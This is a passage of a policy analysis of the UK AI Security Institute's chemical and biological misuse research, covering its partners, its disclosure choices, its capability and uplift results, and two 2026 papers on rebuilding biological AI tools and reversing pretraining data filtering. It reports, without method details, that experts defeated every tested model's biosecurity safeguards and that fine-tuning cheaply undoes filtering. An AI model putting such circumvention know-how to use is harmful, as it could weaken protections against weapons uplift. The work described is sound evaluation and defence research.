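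Dstl is an obvious partner for work on chem-bio misuse. It has about 4,800 staff, mostly at Porton Down in Wiltshire and Portsdown Hill in Hampshire, and its responsibilities include chemical and biological defence, according to the UK government's *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons*. It can probably offer AISI security-cleared scientists who understand the practical obstacles to making chemical and biological weapons.

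It is less clear when AISI's partnership with Dstl began. Kyle said in Munich that AISI "will collaborate" with Dstl, but ten days later he told Onwurah that the two already worked closely together. In Munich he may have been publicly acknowledging an existing relationship, since AISI had said in May 2024 that it was working with government experts on the capabilities of most concern. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) records that a minister again named Dstl as a close partner in November 2025.

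None of these statements explains whether Dstl writes questions, checks answers, supplies intelligence or runs laboratory experiments for AISI. The AI Security Institute's 2026 job advert, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, gives only a hint, because it lists experience at Dstl or the Ministry of Defence as an advantage alongside experience at a university, a public health body or a biotechnology company. Dstl's Porton Down site is due to receive £580 million under the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), but that money is for a network of national biosecurity centres, and the government has not presented it as funding for AI tests.

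### Methods and money

Nothing in the February announcements suggests that AISI changed the methods it used in 2024 to test for chem-bio misuse. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025) lists a "standing capability" to evaluate how AI could assist chemical and biological misuse among the achievements of the previous two years. It presents the work as a single effort that continued through the change of name. AISI does not publish the full scope of its methods, however, so a change could have gone unnoticed.

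Even the subject's greater prominence has been uneven. Ministers have continued to give chemical and biological weapons as their leading example of what AISI studies, as in a later written answer in Hansard. But in late 2026 AISI's website gave seven examples of its research areas, from cyber misuse to societal resilience, and omitted chem-bio misuse, although AISI had advertised posts in its chem-bio team only a few months earlier.

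On the same page, AISI says its funding is £66 million a year but does not break this down by team. The chem-bio team may have received a larger share after February 2025, perhaps from money that would once have gone to research on bias, but the published total is not enough to tell.

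## The May 2025 research agenda and what has been disclosed since

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our Research Agenda* on 6 May 2025. It describes what AISI planned to study at the time and why. AISI hoped it would persuade other organisations to work on the same problems, bring money into the field and attract collaborators.

AISI expected its research to have an effect in three ways. The first, which it called "state awareness", was to keep decision-makers in the British and American governments, and their national security partners, informed about advanced AI. The second was to help turn research findings into international standards and protocols. The third was to act as an independent technical partner to AI companies, testing their models and reporting dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Only the work on standards and protocols depends much on publication, because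 AISI can brief a minister or warn a company in private.

The agenda lists six risk domains:

1. Cyber misuse: the use of AI to carry out or support attacks on computer systems.
2. Dual-use science: AI that is highly capable at scientific tasks, and its misuse.
3. Criminal misuse: the use of AI to support a range of other crimes.
4. Autonomous systems: AI that escalates out of control or does harm without meaningful human oversight.
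5. Societal resilience: risks that emerge as people and businesses adopt AI widely.
6. Human influence: the use of AI to manipulate, persuade or deceive people.

AISI wrote in a footnote that the agenda would leave out the details of its work on dual-use science. The other five domains each have their own section, including societal resilience, which AISI had only just begun to study. AISI gave no reason in the footnote, although elsewhere in the agenda it cited the sensitivity of its work.

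### Chem-bio misuse and the selection criteria

AISI said it chooses research areas by looking for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced AI particularly worsens, and solutions that a government-backed research organisation is best placed to deliver.

Chem-bio misuse easily meets the severity test. A pandemic could cause widespread harm, and even a much smaller chemical attack would threaten national security, which alone is enough to meet the test. However, the test concerns potential harm, so it does not distinguish likely attacks from very unlikely ones.

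It is harder to establish whether advanced AI makes the danger particularly worse. When the agenda appeared, AISI had published test results showing that models knew a great deal of chemistry and biology, but no laboratory evidence that they helped people use that knowledge. The words "most advanced" are also a problem, because some of the relevant systems are small, specialised models that design or analyse proteins. Many of their developers let anyone download them. AISI does study these models. In August 2026, it advertised for someone to lead research on what specialised biological models can do, whether their computational results hold up in experiments, and which safeguards might work on them.

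The last consideration is about solutions to the risk. AISI is well placed to test a model's safeguards, for the reasons it gave in 2024, but other defences against a biological attack have little to do with testing models. Ministers have since given some of that work to a new laboratory, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). It will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. It will be an independent non-profit, with £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory still counts as government-backed, but its independence suggests that ministers do not think all such work has to happen inside the state.

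### The missing section

Elsewhere in the agenda, AISI named chemical and biological risks among the most serious it studied and listed Dstl as a partner. It also listed dual-use science among the domains most in need of better capability elicitation, meaning techniques that draw out everything a model can do so that tests do not underestimate it. The team that attacks models' safeguards was working with the dual-use science team to model how different types of attacker might proceed.

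The section on cyber misuse is far more informative. AISI explained how it identified dangerous scenarios with the National Cyber Security Centre, worked out which abilities a model would need in each, and built tests for those abilities. It had more than 80 automated evaluations, with tasks up to the level of a cybersecurity expert, and it used specialists to probe for abilities that the automated tests missed. Its published plans included attacks on simulated company networks and an uplift study comparing less skilled people working with AI and with the internet alone. AISI had already been running uplift studies in chemistry and biology a year earlier, but a reader who knew only the agenda could easily conclude that the cyber team was ahead.

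There is a good argument for disclosing less about chemical and biological tests than about cyber tests. Describing either would help attackers, but a software company can often repair a flaw soon after learning of it, whereas a new vaccine or treatment takes much longer. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well without being more capable.

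This justifies keeping the tasks and risk models secret, but not omitting the whole section. AISI could have given the number of evaluations, the balance between chemistry and biology, and its broad aims without describing any tasks. It published similar details in May 2024, when it gave the number of questions and the size of each expert baseline. Because the agenda leaves this information out, outside scientists cannot judge whether AISI is neglecting chemistry, and funders cannot see which gaps they might fill. AISI can still brief chosen partners in private, but that favours organisations it already knows, and the agenda was supposed to attract new ones.

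AISI had described the work publicly three months earlier. Under its old name, the AI Safety Institute, it advertised for a behavioural scientist to join the chem-bio team, and a copy of the advert was on the job site Jobijoba by 10 February 2025. The successful applicant would help run online studies, randomised controlled trials in laboratories, and projects inside organisations to measure how much AI tools help experts and non-experts. The team was also studying whether models could give detailed laboratory instructions, solve problems from images, design new or modified biological agents, and complete tasks on their own.

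### Results in the Frontier AI Trends Report

Seven months after the agenda, AISI published some of the missing results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The report draws on two years of research on more than 30 unnamed AI systems. Its chemistry and biology tests go well beyond the factual questions used in 2024.

| Task | Standard of comparison | Result by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions, more than 280 in each subject | Experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry | Models passed the experts in both subjects during 2024; the best biology score was about 60% above theirs |
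| Written advice on failed experiments | Experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry | A model first passed the experts in mid-2024; the best score was almost 90% above theirs |
| Advice based on images from the laboratory | Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | A model passed the experts for the first time in spring 2025, on two of the tasks |
| Writing a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment | A ten-point scale, where a score below five means something essential is missing | Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024 |
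| Designing plasmids, small circles of DNA used in genetic engineering | No human comparison | Models could find the DNA sequences they needed but struggled to complete a design |

The percentages above the expert level are relative. A biology score 60% higher than the experts' 38% is about 61%, so the best model still missed nearly two-fifths of the marks. The experts' low scores show that the questions were difficult, and perhaps also that most scientists' expertise is narrow.

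These tests measure what a model can do alone. AISI also reported an uplift study in which people without a scientific background wrote protocols for a virology experiment. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with a leading AI model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is a large effect, but a ratio of odds differs from a ratio of success rates, and AISI did not publish the success rates. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the AI group's rate would be about 54%. If only 2% had, it would be about 9%.

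AISI's laboratory evidence is thinner. It had some of the protocols tested in a laboratory and found them feasible. It also said that novices with access to a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no numbers and no result for a comparison group. People who consult a model often may also be more persistent or better organised, so the correlation does not show that the model caused their success.

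The report also covers safeguards against biological misuse, which AISI considers among the strongest that companies have built. AISI compared two models released six months apart. An expert needed about ten minutes to defeat the older model's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the newer model's. But AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. It also noted that a model that complies with a harmful request may still give a wrong or unusable answer.

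AISI acknowledged that performance in controlled tests may not carry over to the real world. But it may also have underestimated what models can do, because it often could not train them further and did not always give them the best supporting software. As in May 2024, language models graded many of the answers, with the same risk of error.

### Two papers on biological AI tools

On 26 October 2026, AISI published two posts on specialised biological models, each with a full paper. Both concern ways to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. A developer can keep a tool's code private, or remove hazardous material from the training data before releasing the tool.

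The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces an experiment on private code, which AISI ran with SecureBio. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, had already published a brief on the subject in July, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave four AI coding agents the training data for a published tool and either the summary or the full text of the paper describing it. The agents had 12 hours to build a working version on a single graphics processor, without internet access. The score was the new tool's performance on one measure as a percentage of the original's.

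The results varied by tool. All four agents matched a private program that designs drug-like molecules, with average scores between 99% and 102%. On ProteinMPNN, which proposes a protein sequence to fit a given shape, the best attempt reached 112.5%, while the tool's own training code reached 89% in the same time. No agent clearly rebuilt the most complex tool, RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures. One agent appeared to match it but had mostly returned copies of known proteins. An average attempt cost between $13 and $31, depending on the tool.

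These scores overstate what the agents achieved. Each covers only part of what a tool does, and the agents could tune their versions to the measure being tested. They may also have remembered published code from their own training. An automated check found clear or possible signs of this in 24 of the 72 attempts, 17 of them on ProteinMPNN. The agents also had the training data, which someone copying a private tool would first have to obtain. The failure on RFdiffusion3 is hard to interpret because the original code also failed within the 12-hour limit. Still, the experiment gives developers good reason to doubt that withholding a tool's code is enough to prevent copying when they publish a detailed description of it.

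The second post, the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), is about removing hazardous data. The method had looked promising in language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text on dual-use topics out of a model's training data. Stephen Casper worked at AISI. The University of Oxford (2025) called the protection resilient because it survived 10,000 steps of further training on the filtered topics.

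In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested data filtering on models that learn patterns in protein sequences. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. As the models grew, those trained without viral proteins improved only about 36% as much as the others at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

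The protection did not last, because further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing time even on the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that someone with a suitable dataset could undo the filtering in the earlier language model for less than $100, which makes ten thousand training steps a small expense.

The study used only one family of models, trained each version only once, and measured performance on viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm. It also left out the cost of finding the data, although most of the protein data is already public. Even so, the two papers together suggest that control over the most hazardous data becomes more important if agents can rebuild a tool from its description and an attacker can cheaply reverse the filtering. Filtering out only some groups of viruses mainly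 affected the models' performance on those groups, so restricting access to a small amount of data might hold back a specific capability without greatly hindering other research.

### A pattern of selective disclosure

These publications are consistent with a rough policy. AISI has published general trends, the types of study it runs and research on safeguards, but has withheld its risk models, the details of its high-risk tasks and the chemistry and biology scores of individual commercial models. The filtering study makes a similar division within one paper. It warns that its main conclusion could itself be hazardous, but argues that developers need to know it. It reports the method and results, but the models, the data and the code for the further training were withheld.

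The contrast with cyber misuse has continued. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 2026 cyber evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, but no chemical or biological evaluation of a named model since the agenda. Researchers reported individual scores for named coding agents in the October experiment, but they were testing them on ordinary protein and drug design.

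However, AISI has never published such a policy, and there are other explanations. Both October papers had co-authors at outside organisations, who may have wanted to publish, and two posts on one day are little to generalise from. The laboratory study of novices does not fit the pattern well either, because its success rates would help outsiders judge the risk and AISI could probably publish them without describing the task. In December 2025, AISI said it aimed to release more of this research and to publish regular editions of the trends report, but its list of posts showed no second edition by late October 2026.

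### Evidence from outside AISI

Tests by other organisations support AISI's finding that models know a great deal and can do some of the computer work. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that leading models matched or beat biologists with PhDs on well-documented technical procedures but had more mixed results on tasks that required creativity. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) announces a review that focuses mainly on the gap between such scores and an estimate of actual danger.

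Uplift trials measure part of that distance. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices without them. Laboratory trials have produced weaker results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI on laboratory tasks related to virology. They estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025) had only ten participants and was also inconclusive.

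This is consistent with AISI's figure of 4.7, which concerns writing a protocol rather than carrying it out. People can get good instructions from a model and still lack the skill to follow them or to notice when the model is wrong. The laboratory trials make it harder to argue that the models of 2025 had turned beginners into competent virologists. They are weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are much more capable.

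The outside evidence therefore supports making chem-bio misuse a research priority, because the possible harm is severe and the models are improving quickly, but it does not show that AI has already made an attack much easier. The evidence is weakest on people with scientific training, who may matter most because they need less help to become dangerous and are better able to spot a model's mistakes. The laboratory trials tested novices. AISI's advert of early 2025 covered experts as well as non-experts, so the institute may already have unpublished results on experts.
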